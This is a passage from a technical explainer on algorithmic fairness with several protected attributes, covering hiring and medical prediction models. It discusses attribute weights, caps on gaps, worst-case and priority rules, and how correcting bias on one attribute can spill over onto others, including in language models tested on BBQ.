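Other figures confirm that the Asian estimate is fragile. The Asian gap without a penalty dropped from 0.24 to 0.15 between the two versions, although the sample grew by less than 1%. The December version's true positive rates for each group imply a third value for the Asian gap, 0.20, and a Hispanic non-white gap of 0.03 instead of 0.07. The finding that the search can help the larger groups with little loss is more reliable than any number for Asian patients.

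### What the scoring rule decides

Automatic search spares the designer from guessing the weights, but the designer still makes a value judgement when choosing the scoring rule. With the group sizes in the December version, population-weighted scoring gives the Black gap 66% of the weight in the score, the Hispanic non-white gap 22% and the Asian gap 12%. In the revised result, only the Asian gap of 0.10 remained. The weights therefore removed 84% of the unfairness under population-weighted scoring, 66% under equally weighted scoring and 33% under worst-group scoring.

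These shares depend on who counts as a member of each group. The December results list 2,678 Hispanic non-white patients, but the appendix lists 32,927, or 48% of the sample, beside a white share of 79%. The appendix figure cannot be right as labelled, because the white and non-white shares cannot add up to more than 100%. If the search used it, the Hispanic non-white gap would get 77% of the total and the Black gap 19%. A coding error can therefore give one group four times the influence of another, even if the designer never sets a weight by hand.

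The score also leaves out sensitivity. Only about 4% of the patients developed kidney failure, so a model that flagged nobody would be 96% accurate, slightly better than the model without a penalty. It would also have no gaps between groups, because its true positive rate would be zero for all of them. This useless model would score better than any in the table under all three of the designer's possible rules. The search did not find it, but worst-group scoring at α = 0.1 led to a model closer to it, with accuracy still at 0.95 but sensitivity down from 0.36 to 0.29. Nakamoto and colleagues rightly reject some of the comparison models because their sensitivity is extremely low, and the score should take sensitivity into account too.

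### Testing whether the weights matter

However the employer chooses its weights, it should check whether other reasonable weights would change its decision. Suppose it has two finished models with these gaps.

| | Sex gap | Race gap | Age gap | Weights of 1/3 each | Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.050 | 0.052 |

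Equal weights favor B. Moving some weight from age to sex and race favors A.

The employer can find the point at which the answer changes. Model A is better by 0.03 on both sex and race and worse by 0.08 on age. If the weights add up to 1 and age has weight w, A's total minus B's is

0.08w − 0.03(1 − w) = 0.11w − 0.03

This is zero at w = 0.27. Model A wins if age has less than 27% of the weight and B wins if it has more, no matter how the employer divides the rest between sex and race. People can therefore discuss whether age should have more or less than 27% of the weight without agreeing on all three weights.

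The employer can also calculate what share of the possible weight combinations favors each model. Model A wins in 47% of cases if every combination is equally likely, but in only 33% if each attribute must have a weight of at least 0.2. Neither model is a clear winner, so naming one without giving the weights would mislead readers.

The form of the penalty needs the same test. If the employer squares the gaps, B wins under both sets of weights because A's age gap is large. With squared gaps and equal weights on sex and race, A wins only if age has less than 16% of the total weight.

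Errors in measuring the gaps can matter as much as the weights. Under equal weights, A would tie with B if A's age gap were 0.10 instead of 0.12. With 500 younger and 500 older applicants in the test data and selection rates near 40%, the standard error of the age gap is about 0.03. The employer should therefore repeat the comparison on random resamples of the data and count how often each model scores better.

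The employer has to retrain to see how the weights affect training. Comparing finished models takes almost no effort, but it does not show this. If the employer's managers proposed weights on age between 0.2 and 0.6, it could train models at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, each on several resamples. If the gaps vary more between resamples than between weights, the exact weight is not worth much more debate.

### Weights chosen to flatter a model

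A company can also use this calculation to choose weights after it has seen the results. Suppose its engineers have spent a year on model A, which is 13% worse than B under equal weights. If the company adopts weights of 0.4 for sex, 0.4 for race and 0.2 for age, it can announce that A has 15% less weighted unfairness than B. It can justify the change by saying that sex and race have a longer history of legal exclusion than age. If its engineers had built B instead, the company could have cited the hiring experiments as an equally respectable reason to give age the most weight.

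This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that tries several sets of weights and finds one set's results sensible may sincerely believe that it has found the right weights. Any model with the smallest gap on just one attribute can rank first if that attribute gets enough weight, and each additional attribute adds another way for a model to rank first. Automatic search has the same weakness, since a team could run all 30 scoring combinations in the kidney study and publish the one it liked best. Nakamoto and colleagues say that their framework suits "a priori specified benchmarks" for choosing among the rules and values of α, which is good advice for attribute weights as well.

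Before it trains the models that it will compare, the employer should write down:

- the attributes and groups in the penalty, and those it left out, with reasons
- the measure of each gap and the data for the final test
- the weights or the range of acceptable weights, the evidence for them, and who set them
- whether it adds the gaps, squares them or uses only the largest, and the value of λ or α
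- for a search, the range of candidate weights, the number of draws and the random seed
- the lowest acceptable accuracy and sensitivity
- how small a difference between two models counts as a tie, and how it will break one

A dated copy with someone outside the team, such as an auditor, makes the record harder to rewrite.

Later changes to the weights should be allowed. Ten of the 26 people in the credit study revised their rankings once they understood the measures better, and an employer that sees a 12-point age gap may reasonably conclude that it gave age too little weight. It should then record the reason, test the new weights on data not used to make the change, and publish both results. In the example, it would publish the totals of 0.057 and 0.050 alongside 0.044 and 0.052, as well as the six gaps, so that readers can apply their own weights.

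## Using limits, worst-case rules or strict priority instead

The people who wrote their own fairness criteria for the credit model stated requirements instead of weights. A designer can implement such requirements directly by capping each gap, minimizing the largest gap, or closing the gaps in a fixed order.

### A cap on each gap

The employer can instead set a limit on each gap, for example 3 percentage points for sex and 5 each for race and age, and then train the most accurate model that stays within those limits. Managers and applicants can understand a limit of 5 points, but they can't tell from a weight of 0.4 how large the gap will be.

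A cap that restricts the model has the same effect as some weight. In the earlier example with one adjustable number, t, a weight of 4 on sex and none on age gives the loss t² + 4(0.20 − t)². It is lowest at t = 0.16, where the age gap, 0.05 + 0.5t, is 0.13. If the employer caps the age gap at 0.10, t cannot exceed 0.10. The loss is still falling at that point, so training stops exactly there. The implied weight follows from the slopes:

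1. At t = 0.10, the slope of the loss is 2t − 8(0.20 − t) = −0.6.
2. A squared penalty on age, w × (0.05 + 0.5t)², has a slope of 0.10w at the same point.
3. The two slopes cancel when w = 6.

A weight of 6 on age would therefore have produced the same model, but the employer could not have known this number before training.

Every binding cap also increases the prediction loss. Suppose the employer caps only the sex gap and otherwise minimizes the prediction loss. A cap of 0.10 requires t = 0.10 and adds 0.0100 to the loss, while a cap of 0.09 adds 0.0121. Tightening the cap from 0.10 to 0.09 therefore adds 0.0021. The employer should calculate this increase for each cap, because a cap that looks modest can add a lot to the loss.

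A cap that the model would meet anyway has an implied weight of zero. If the employer caps the age gap at 0.15, training does nothing to reduce the gap from 0.13. Caps can also be impossible to meet together. In this example, a cap of 0.09 on the sex gap requires t to be at least 0.11, while a cap of 0.10 on the age gap requires t to be at most 0.10. The employer then has to decide which cap to loosen, which again means ranking the attributes.

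A cap can occasionally be based on a legal standard. Under the EEOC's "four-fifths rule", the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In New York City's example, the highest rate for any race is 51.7%, so the others must reach 41.4%, which caps the gap at 10.3 percentage points. The rule has no figure for age or disability. Where no outside standard exists, choosing a cap is as much a judgment as choosing a weight, although a cap is easier to discuss.

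### When no weight gives the same result

Some solutions found by capping a gap cannot be reached with any choice of weights. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that suitable weights exist if the loss and the gaps are convex (bowl-shaped), which they rarely are in neural networks. In their simple counterexample, the goal is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The best permitted value is x = π/6. If the designer instead minimizes cos x + c × sin x, no weight c gives a value between the two endpoints. Every weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which reduces sin x far more than necessary.

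If a model is trained with positive weights and each gap is then capped at the level that model reached, no other model within the caps can have a lower prediction loss, because its weighted total would also have been lower. This is compatible with the statement by Nakamoto and colleagues that each penalized regression has a constrained one with the same solution. The reverse does not always hold, since the model with the lowest prediction loss under a set of caps may not have the lowest weighted total for any choice of positive weights.

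In an experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the weight during training reached the target with 15 of 20 settings and was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, so the experiment shows that weights take a lot of work to tune, a weaker claim than the proof.

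Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability matters more to an employer. Lowering a weight from 4 to 3 looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a cap from 5 points to 8 openly relaxes a requirement. That is a strong reason to use caps where a law or contract sets a limit. They accept that weights suit preferences with no natural threshold.

### How training finds the weights behind the caps

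A common way to train with caps is to let the weights change until the model meets them. After each round, the rule is

new weight = old weight + step × (gap − cap), but never less than zero

In the example with the age cap of 0.10, suppose the employer fully retrains the model after each weight update and uses a step of 20. The weight rises from 0 to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, and approaches 1.2, while the age gap falls from 0.130 to 0.115 and then toward 0.100. The final weight is 1.2 and not 6 because it multiplies the gap instead of its square. With a step of 100, the weight keeps alternating between 0 and 3, and the age gap between 0.130 and 0.055.

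Such oscillations also occur in practice. *AL-CoLe* (2025) describes models trained on the COMPAS data with limits on how much a prediction may change when only a defendant's gender or race changes. The weights oscillated under the basic rule, especially those for limits that were harder to meet. They were steadier with an augmented Lagrangian, a variant that adds a squared penalty on violations.

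Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, made caps practical for almost any standard classifier. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Turn the current weights on the caps into sample weights and labels, much as in the kidney study, and train an ordinary classifier.
2. Measure how far the classifier exceeds each cap.
3. Shift weight toward the caps with the largest violations.

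The weights respond exponentially to gaps above their caps. If the sex gap stayed 5 points above its cap and the age gap 1 point above for 50 rounds, at a learning rate of 1, the weight on sex would become 7.4 times the weight on age. The final classifier is a random mix of the classifiers from all rounds.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets and usually removed most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. They gave all groups the same cap, so the tests don't show what happens when one attribute has a stricter cap. Using a random mix of classifiers is awkward in hiring, because two applicants with identical résumés can get different answers. A designer can choose a single classifier instead, but may lose some accuracy or slightly exceed a cap.

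Later researchers have extended this work. In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco allow more than two possible outcomes and several fairness definitions at once, each with its own limit. They report fairness improvements of up to 92%, but they formulate the problem for one protected attribute. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), Jiang and Dobriban handle several attributes by adjusting a finished classifier. But they use different thresholds for different groups, which US employers may not do for race or sex.

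Intersectional groups multiply the number of caps. Under the formula in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), two sexes, seven race groups and two age groups make 28 intersectional groups and 54 caps on selection rates. Many of those groups would be tiny, and a strict cap could force the model to correct for chance differences. Agarwal and colleagues therefore loosen each cap, by less for larger groups.

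Meeting a cap in training does not guarantee that the model will meet it for new applicants. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) compared capped and penalized training on US census data. They noted that no existing algorithm has guarantees for the general problem of capped training. With five groups defined by marital status, a model with a carefully tuned penalty met every cap in training but eventually exceeded the one for divorced people on test data. The capped methods performed about as well overall and were less sensitive to their settings.

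In another test, Kliachkin and colleagues limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. With one of the two methods they considered the best compromise, the measure of unequal selection rates on test data fell only from 0.098 to 0.083, while the error rate rose from 20.9% to 22.3%. An employer that cares about selection rates should therefore check them separately and set the training cap a little below the real limit.

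Researchers disagree about how much computation constrained methods need. Nakamoto and colleagues criticize these methods as unstable and computationally demanding, although in their own simulations Fairlearn's constrained method ran faster than theirs. Ramirez and colleagues measured an overhead of about 5% in one setting and less than 2% in another, while each fixed weight a designer tries requires another full training run.

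### Minimizing the largest gap

A worst-case rule chooses the model whose largest gap is smallest, which can be a model that a weighted sum would not choose whatever the weights. Suppose three models are equally accurate, and the employer gives sex a weight of w and race a weight of 1 − w.

| Model | Sex gap | Race gap | Weighted sum | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10w | 0.10 |
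| Q | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| R | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10(1 − w) | 0.10 |

Either w or 1 − w is at most one half, so P or R always has a weighted sum of 0.05 or less. No value of w therefore selects model Q, although many people would consider it the fairest of the three. The worst-case rule selects Q, as would a cap of 0.07 on each gap.

Squaring the gaps helps in this case because Q is then chosen if w is between 0.36 and 0.64. But if both of Q's gaps were 0.08, it would not be chosen under any set of weights, even with squaring. An employer could also use P for a randomly chosen half of its applicants and R for the other half. The expected gaps would then be no more than 0.05 on both attributes, so Agarwal and colleagues' method does not need Q.

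This limitation of weighted sums may matter less in practice than in theory. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (Varam and AlHajri, 2026) repeats the criticism but also cites a 2022 study in which well-tuned weighted sums often matched more elaborate methods.

A designer can still rank attributes under a worst-case rule. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, define the quantity to minimize as

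maximum over groups of w(g) × | average loss of group g − average loss of everyone |

The largest difference allowed for a group is the maximum divided by the group's weight. If the maximum is 0.06, a group with a weight of 1 has a loss within 0.06 of the average, and a group with a weight of 0.5 has one within 0.12. The weights therefore have a clear meaning, because halving a group's weight doubles its allowed difference.

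Khani and colleagues also prove that nobody can estimate this maximum from a finite sample if every possible group has the same weight. Estimation becomes possible if the weights shrink with group size, for example in proportion to the square root of a group's share of the population. A group with 25% of the people then has a weight of 0.5 and a group with 1% has a weight of 0.1, so the guarantee for the smaller group is five times looser. The impossibility result does not apply to an employer that lists a few sizeable groups in advance.

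The rule also depends on whether the designer minimizes the largest gap between groups or the largest error rate of any group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, minimize the largest error rate, which avoids the leveling down described earlier. They prove that no group then has a higher error rate than it would in a model that equalizes error rates across groups. Their method retrains the model repeatedly, multiplying each group's weight each time by the exponential of its error rate times a learning rate. If two groups have error rates of 30% and 10% and the learning rate is 1, the first group's weight grows by 22% relative to the second's in that round.

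Minimizing the highest group rate of one kind of error can produce an absurd model. If the employer counts only the suitable applicants whom the model rejects, the best model selects everyone. Diana and colleagues' relaxed version therefore caps that rate for each group and minimizes overall error within that limit.

According to *OxonFair* (2024), a worst-case rule sometimes produces essentially the same model as ordinary training, because ordinary training already gives the lowest possible worst-group error. This does not hold when groups are defined by both the protected attribute and the outcome, such as women who are sick.

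The main danger of a worst-case rule is that one small or hard-to-predict group determines the whole model. Diana and colleagues show that the smallest group's sample size limits how well the result carries over to new data. Groups other than the worst-off can also do worse, as Hispanic non-white patients did under worst-group scoring in the kidney study. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) propose minimizing the highest group error first, then the second highest among the models that remain, and so on.

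This refinement is sensitive to small estimation errors. Suppose one model has error rates of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 for three groups, and another has 0.502, 0 and 0.50. The exact rule selects the first model. If the designer overestimates the lowest achievable maximum error rate by 0.001, an even mix of the two models also qualifies, with rates of 0.501, 0.25 and 0.25. The mix has a lower second-highest error rate, so the rule now selects it, and the lowest error rate rises from 0 to 0.25. Diana and colleagues had to redefine approximate fairness because of this instability.

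### Closing the gaps in a fixed order

Under strict priority, the designer ranks the attributes. For example, training might first make the sex gap as small as possible, then minimize the race gap among the models that achieve that minimum. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives the general form, which is to minimize the second objective among the minimizers of the first.

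Strict priority is appealing because the designer can rank the goals without assigning them numerical weights. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) argues that users can often agree that one goal matters more but would struggle to justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33. It also concedes that some goals have no natural order.

With strict priority, though, the result depends heavily on the order of the attributes. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a gain on a lower-priority objective as "not exchangeable for degradation" of a higher one. If sex comes first, a model with a sex gap of 0.009 and an age gap of 0.30 therefore beats one with a sex gap of 0.010 and an age gap of 0.02. Hardly anyone who says that sex matters more than age means this. In the example with one adjustable number, putting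 sex first gives a sex gap of 0 and an age gap of 0.15, while putting age first gives a sex gap of 0.30 and an age gap of 0.

The designer also has to give accuracy a place in the order. If accuracy comes last, a model that selects nobody beats any model that still has a gap between groups, because it has none. If accuracy comes first, there may be almost no models left to choose between on fairness. Requiring a minimum level of accuracy is more sensible than either.

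Designers can soften strict priority by treating small differences as ties, but comparing models in pairs can then leave no winner. Suppose three models have sex gaps of 0.010, 0.018 and 0.026 and age gaps of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, and differences in the sex gap of up to 0.01 count as ties. The second model beats the first on age, the third beats the second on age, and the first beats the third on sex. The employer can avoid this cycle by keeping every model within 0.01 of the smallest sex gap and then choosing the one with the smallest age gap, which is the second. This is equivalent to capping the sex gap at 0.020, which is 0.01 above the smallest gap available.

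Strict priority has another problem when there are many goals. *Fair Feature Selection* (2023) warns that the last goal in a long priority order could be hard to improve. The paper found that a search that put accuracy and fairness in priority order did better than one without priorities, even when the results were judged without priorities. However, that search had only two goals to rank, because the paper combined four fairness measures into one.

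Unlike strict priority, correcting for attributes one after another need not rank them. In *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) adjust scores after training. If the first step corrects for sex, a woman at the 80th percentile among women gets the average of the men's and women's scores at that percentile, weighted by group size. The next step does the same for race. In their theory, the order does not affect the final scores if the designer removes both gaps completely.

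In a test on income predictions for about 600,000 people in ten US states, correcting for both gender and race cut a combined measure of unfairness from 0.354 to 0.009, with a modest loss of predictive performance. Correcting for race alone, however, lowered the predictions for women outside the minority racial group. Designers can also leave a chosen share of each gap in place, which works like a cap for each attribute.

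The method has two drawbacks for hiring. It needs each applicant's sex and race when scoring, which carries the legal risk described earlier. Each step also compares groups on only one attribute, so gaps between intersectional groups can remain.

### Adjusting several weights automatically

Automatic adjustment can serve different goals. The multipliers that enforce a cap change until the model meets a limit that somebody chose. Varam and AlHajri review many other methods that adjust weights to keep one objective from dominating training, for instance by equalizing gradient sizes. Those methods treat all objectives as equally important, so an employer that used one on its fairness penalties could undo its own ranking without noticing.

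In Varam and AlHajri's method for unequal objectives, each step follows the gradient of the main objective as closely as possible while guaranteeing every other objective a chosen fraction, τ, of its maximum progress. Suppose the gradients of the sex and age gaps have equal size and partly conflict, with a cosine of −0.6 between them. If reducing the sex gap is the main objective and τ is 0.1, the step makes 58% of the maximum progress on the sex gap and 10% of the maximum on the age gap.

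Despite the method's name, the main objective does not always come first. If the gradients for sex and age point in exactly opposite directions, keeping the guarantee for age makes the sex gap slightly worse. If several of the other objectives conflict directly, there may be no suitable step. Varam and AlHajri tested the method on compressing neural networks, so its value for fairness is unknown.

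*Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (Zhou, Mareček and Shorten, 2025) studies fairness penalties whose proper weighting is unknown and may change over time. Its example is a website that sells political advertising and could measure equal opportunity for parties by money spent, people reached or number of shares. After each decision, the algorithm receives a reward equal to the income minus the fairness penalties. A graph records which penalties each decision affects and which other decisions' rewards it reveals. The algorithm gradually learns which decisions give the highest total reward.

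An employer that hires continuously could use a similar approach, but it would be experimenting on real applicants and would have to wait months to learn how well someone did the job. Someone would also still have to decide how much age should count relative to race, because the algorithm needs a penalty set for each fairness problem.

### Which rule fits which reason

| Reason for treating attributes differently | Suitable rule | Main caution |
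|---|---|---|
| A law, contract or company policy sets a maximum | A cap on each gap | Check it on new data |
| Evidence shows more discrimination, or more harm, on one attribute | Weights | Check for counting the same gap twice |
| No ranking seems defensible | The smallest possible largest gap | Exclude or pool groups too small to measure |
| One attribute has an overriding claim | Strict priority with a tolerance | Set a minimum accuracy first |
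| The attribute is hidden or poorly recorded | A loose cap while collecting better data | A small measured gap may be wrong |
| The labels are biased | Repair the labels first | Every rule relies on the measured gap |

An employer can cap every gap, then use weights to choose among the models that meet the caps. The choice between the two finished models compared earlier depended on whether age had more or less than 27% of the weight. A cap of 0.10 on each gap would exclude the model with an age gap of 0.12, so the employer would choose the other one without setting weights.

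## Checking what happened to the other attributes

Weights, caps and priority rules control only the gaps they include, so the employer still has to check the gaps on other attributes. In the earlier example about legal duties, a model trained with most of the weight on race cut the race gap from 8 points to 3 but raised the age gap from 6 to 12. An employer that measured only race would have called this a success. Spillover is a change in the gap on one attribute caused by reducing the gap on another, and it can narrow or widen that gap.

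### What to measure after training

To detect spillover, the employer needs a second model, trained on the same data with λ = 0. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the penalty raised the age gap or whether the gap was already there. It should test both models on applicants whose records it did not use in training, and compare:

- the gap on every attribute in its records, including those with a weight of zero
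- the selection rate and true positive rate of each group, as well as the difference between groups
- the same rates for intersectional groups that are large enough to measure
- overall accuracy and sensitivity

Results vary between training runs, so the employer should repeat the comparison on several random splits of the data. It should also compare the new model with its previous way of hiring, because applicants are affected by the whole change and not just the penalty. Older applicants may still fare better under a model whose penalty widened the age gap than they did under the managers.

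### When training ignores an attribute

Most studies of spillover correct for one attribute and ignore another, which is the extreme case of unequal weights. In the best-known comparison, now a few years old, Chen and colleagues applied 11 methods to five datasets on income, reoffending, credit and medical care, using four types of model and repeating each test 20 times. Each dataset had two protected attributes. They corrected for one and checked three measures of the gap on the other. On average, the gap on the ignored attribute grew in 57.5% of cases.

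| Method | What it does | Ignored gap grew | Grew significantly, with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic training examples | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Changes decisions near the threshold | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | Optimizes a fairness measure in training | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Prejudice remover | Adds a fairness penalty to the loss | 70.8% | 45.0% |
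| Reweighting | Gives examples sample weights | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Equalized odds processing | Changes some decisions after training | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 11 methods | | 57.5% | 29.1% |

A method that changed the other gap only by chance would enlarge it about half the time, as reweighting did, and the average of 57.5% is only a little higher than that. The last column is more informative because it leaves out small and random changes. The prejudice remover, the closest of these methods to the penalties discussed so far, caused a large increase in nearly half of the cases.

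Reject option classification can widen the race gap when it corrects for sex. It gives borderline women a favorable decision and borderline men an unfavorable one. White women and non-white men are often borderline, because one of their attributes goes with higher scores and the other with lower ones. The correction therefore gives more favorable decisions to white women and fewer to non-white men.

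Chen and colleagues also found less harm when the two attributes were positively correlated, meaning that people in the favored group for one attribute were more often in the favored group for the other. In the credit card data, where the correlation was −0.07, the gap on the ignored attribute grew in 84% of cases when they corrected for sex and 77% when they corrected for age. In the COMPAS data, where the correlation was +0.07, the figures were 41% and 33%.

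The pattern makes sense, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from ten combinations of dataset and attribute, and every correlation was between −0.07 and +0.10. Two medical surveys from successive years had almost the same correlation, yet the ignored gap grew in about 70% of cases in one and in half of cases in the other. So an employer should measure spillover directly instead of predicting it from correlations.

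Correcting for both attributes at once lowered accuracy by 2.4% on average, only slightly more than the 2.1% for one attribute. But the loss in F1-score roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%, and with the prejudice remover it rose from 3.4% to 10.4%. The F1-score combines the share of selected people who are suitable with the share of suitable people who are selected. Accuracy barely reflects this loss because favorable outcomes are rare in most of these datasets. In the medical surveys, a model that gave nobody the favorable outcome would be about 83% accurate.

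### Methods with little spillover

Later work shows that spillover depends heavily on the method. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on the same five datasets with six types of model. Five of the methods changed the average gap on the ignored attribute by less than 5%. Fair-SMOTE and the newer FairGenerate, which both create synthetic examples, roughly doubled the selection-rate gap on that attribute.

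These percentages can mislead because many of the original gaps were below 5 points, so a doubling may mean an increase of only 3 or 4 points. An average near zero can also result from increases in some datasets and decreases in others. FairMask, for example, changed the ignored gap by less than 4% on average in this study, but it widened that gap half the time in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Xiao and colleagues' own method, correlation tuning, had the least spillover. It changes the recorded sex or race of some people in the training data. In the earlier example of sample weights, an employer had hired 350 of 600 men and 150 of 400 women. The method would record 100 of the hired men as women, leaving 250 people hired out of 500 for each sex. Everything else in the records, including race, stays the same, which is probably why the race gap hardly changes.

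However, changing the sex column has no effect unless the model takes sex as an input. FairMask and MirrorFair, two of the other methods with little spillover, also need the protected attribute as an input. A US employer that used any of these methods for sex or race would therefore run the legal risk described earlier. The remaining method, LTDD, instead removes biased parts of the other inputs. It cut the targeted selection-rate gap by 29% but the true-positive-rate gap by only 3%.

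In *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, Wang and Yang (2025) also found that correcting for one attribute can increase disparities on others. Optimizing for several attributes together gave more balanced improvements and kept accuracy high.

Even then, some attributes combine better than others. *FairEnc* (2026) tests every combination of race, gender, ethnicity and language on a model that detects glaucoma, an eye disease. Correcting for gender and ethnicity together worked better than correcting for either alone, but correcting for race and language together worked worse. A model corrected for all four did well on all of them. All the tests used the same training settings, so better settings might have improved the results for race and language. An employer still has reason to test the whole set of attributes it intends to use, because results for pairs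 may not hold for larger sets.

### From a weight of zero to a small weight

These studies set the weight on one attribute to zero, whereas an employer may give sex twice the weight of age. For fairness penalties, a short argument connects the two cases. Let G be the age term in the penalty and L the rest of the loss, with all other weights fixed. Suppose model M has the lowest total loss when age has weight w, and model M′ has the lowest when age has a larger weight, w′. Then

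L(M) + w × G(M) ≤ L(M′) + w × G(M′)

L(M′) + w′ × G(M′) ≤ L(M) + w′ × G(M)

Adding the two lines gives (w′ − w) × (G(M′) − G(M)) ≤ 0. Since w′ is larger than w, G(M′) cannot be larger than G(M). Raising the weight on age therefore never makes the age term worse, so the age term is at its worst when the weight is zero.

The argument doesn't establish how much a given weight helps. In the earlier example with one adjustable number, a weight of 4 on sex raises the age gap from 0.050 to 0.130 if age has no weight, and to 0.124 if age has a weight of 1. The weight on age therefore prevents only about 8% of the spillover.

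The argument also assumes that training finds the best possible model, and it covers only the penalty computed on the training data, so the gap in decisions about new applicants can behave differently. The studies above show that spillover can be serious, but none of them tests a ratio such as 2 to 1, so an employer with milder weights has to measure the spillover in its own model.

### Language models trained against gender bias

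Spillover also occurs in language models, which learn from examples of good and bad answers instead of a penalty on gaps. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to reduce gender bias and then tested them on nine attributes using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. One question describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and asks who is a bad preschool teacher. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Half of the questions are ambiguous in this way, and the other half include facts that settle the answer.

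The researchers turned 3,847 gender questions into pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer and trained the models to prefer the correct one. Overall accuracy then rose for every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Results on the ambiguous questions alone were less encouraging.

| Accuracy on ambiguous questions, before and after | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
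|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (questions not used in training) | 88.6% → 99.4% | 69.6% → 89.4% | 99.4% → 100% |
| Race | 88.7% → 95.3% | 68.5% → 80.1% | 94.8% → 96.3% |
| Physical appearance | 88.8% → 77.8% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 88.1% → 85.7% |
| Sexual orientation | 92.4% → 92.3% | 73.4% → 67.8% | 96.3% → 94.2% |
| Disability | 76.9% → 79.1% | 50.8% → 46.8% | 91.1% → 95.4% |

Accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. Llama's accuracy also fell significantly on sexual orientation and disability. Qwen's decline of 9 out of 432 questions on sexual orientation may be real too, since the reported p-value of 1.00 would be correct only if gains and losses were equal.

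These declines don't necessarily mean that the models became more prejudiced. On questions about physical appearance that did include enough information, accuracy rose by 25 points for Mistral, 20 for Llama and 9 for Qwen. The models may have become more likely to name a person whether or not the question included enough information, which would raise accuracy on these questions and lower it on the others. Accuracy alone can't show whether this is the explanation, because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers that follow a stereotype from those that don't.

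Some of the improvement may also come from learning the answer format. Before training, Mistral often failed to reply with a single letter, and its number of valid answers rose by 4% to 11% depending on the attribute. Llama and Qwen already followed the format, so this cannot explain their results. But all three models were trained on the same kind of question used to test them, which Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The warning about averages applies more widely, since an overall improvement on disability can hide a decline on the questions where stereotypes can most affect the answer.

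Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They ran 160 experiments, applying four techniques to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and targeting one type of bias at a time (race, gender, religion or profession). The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the experiments. Of the 480 scores for the biases that weren't targeted, 31.5% worsened significantly.

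The two studies measure different things. Chand and colleagues' score combines bias with coherence, the share of test items on which a model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one:

score = coherence × (smaller of S and 100 − S) / 50

S is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. A model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If its coherence drops to 80, it scores 64, although it is no more biased. Much of the reported harm may come from lost coherence. Techniques aimed at bias about professions lowered the professions score by 3.2 points on average, and techniques aimed at race lowered it by the same amount. That suggests general damage to the models more than a transfer of bias from one attribute to another.

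Religion had both the best and the worst spillovers, but the test includes only 78 items on religion, compared with 976 on race, so a few changed answers can produce a large effect. Paraschou and colleagues' study is better evidence of spillover from successful training, because gender bias clearly fell in their models, whereas most of the techniques in the other study did not improve results for the attribute they targeted.

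### Who gains and who loses when a gap closes

A smaller gap does not show who was made worse off to achieve it. Suppose a model selects 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. The employer can close the 10-point gap in three ways.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Gap | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 400 | 10 points | 900 |
| Transfer from men to women | 450 | 450 | 0 | 900 |
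| Leveling down | 400 | 400 | 0 | 800 |
| Leveling up | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |

A fairness penalty on selection rates gives the last three the same score. Leveling down takes interviews from 100 men without helping any women, and hardly anyone would defend it.

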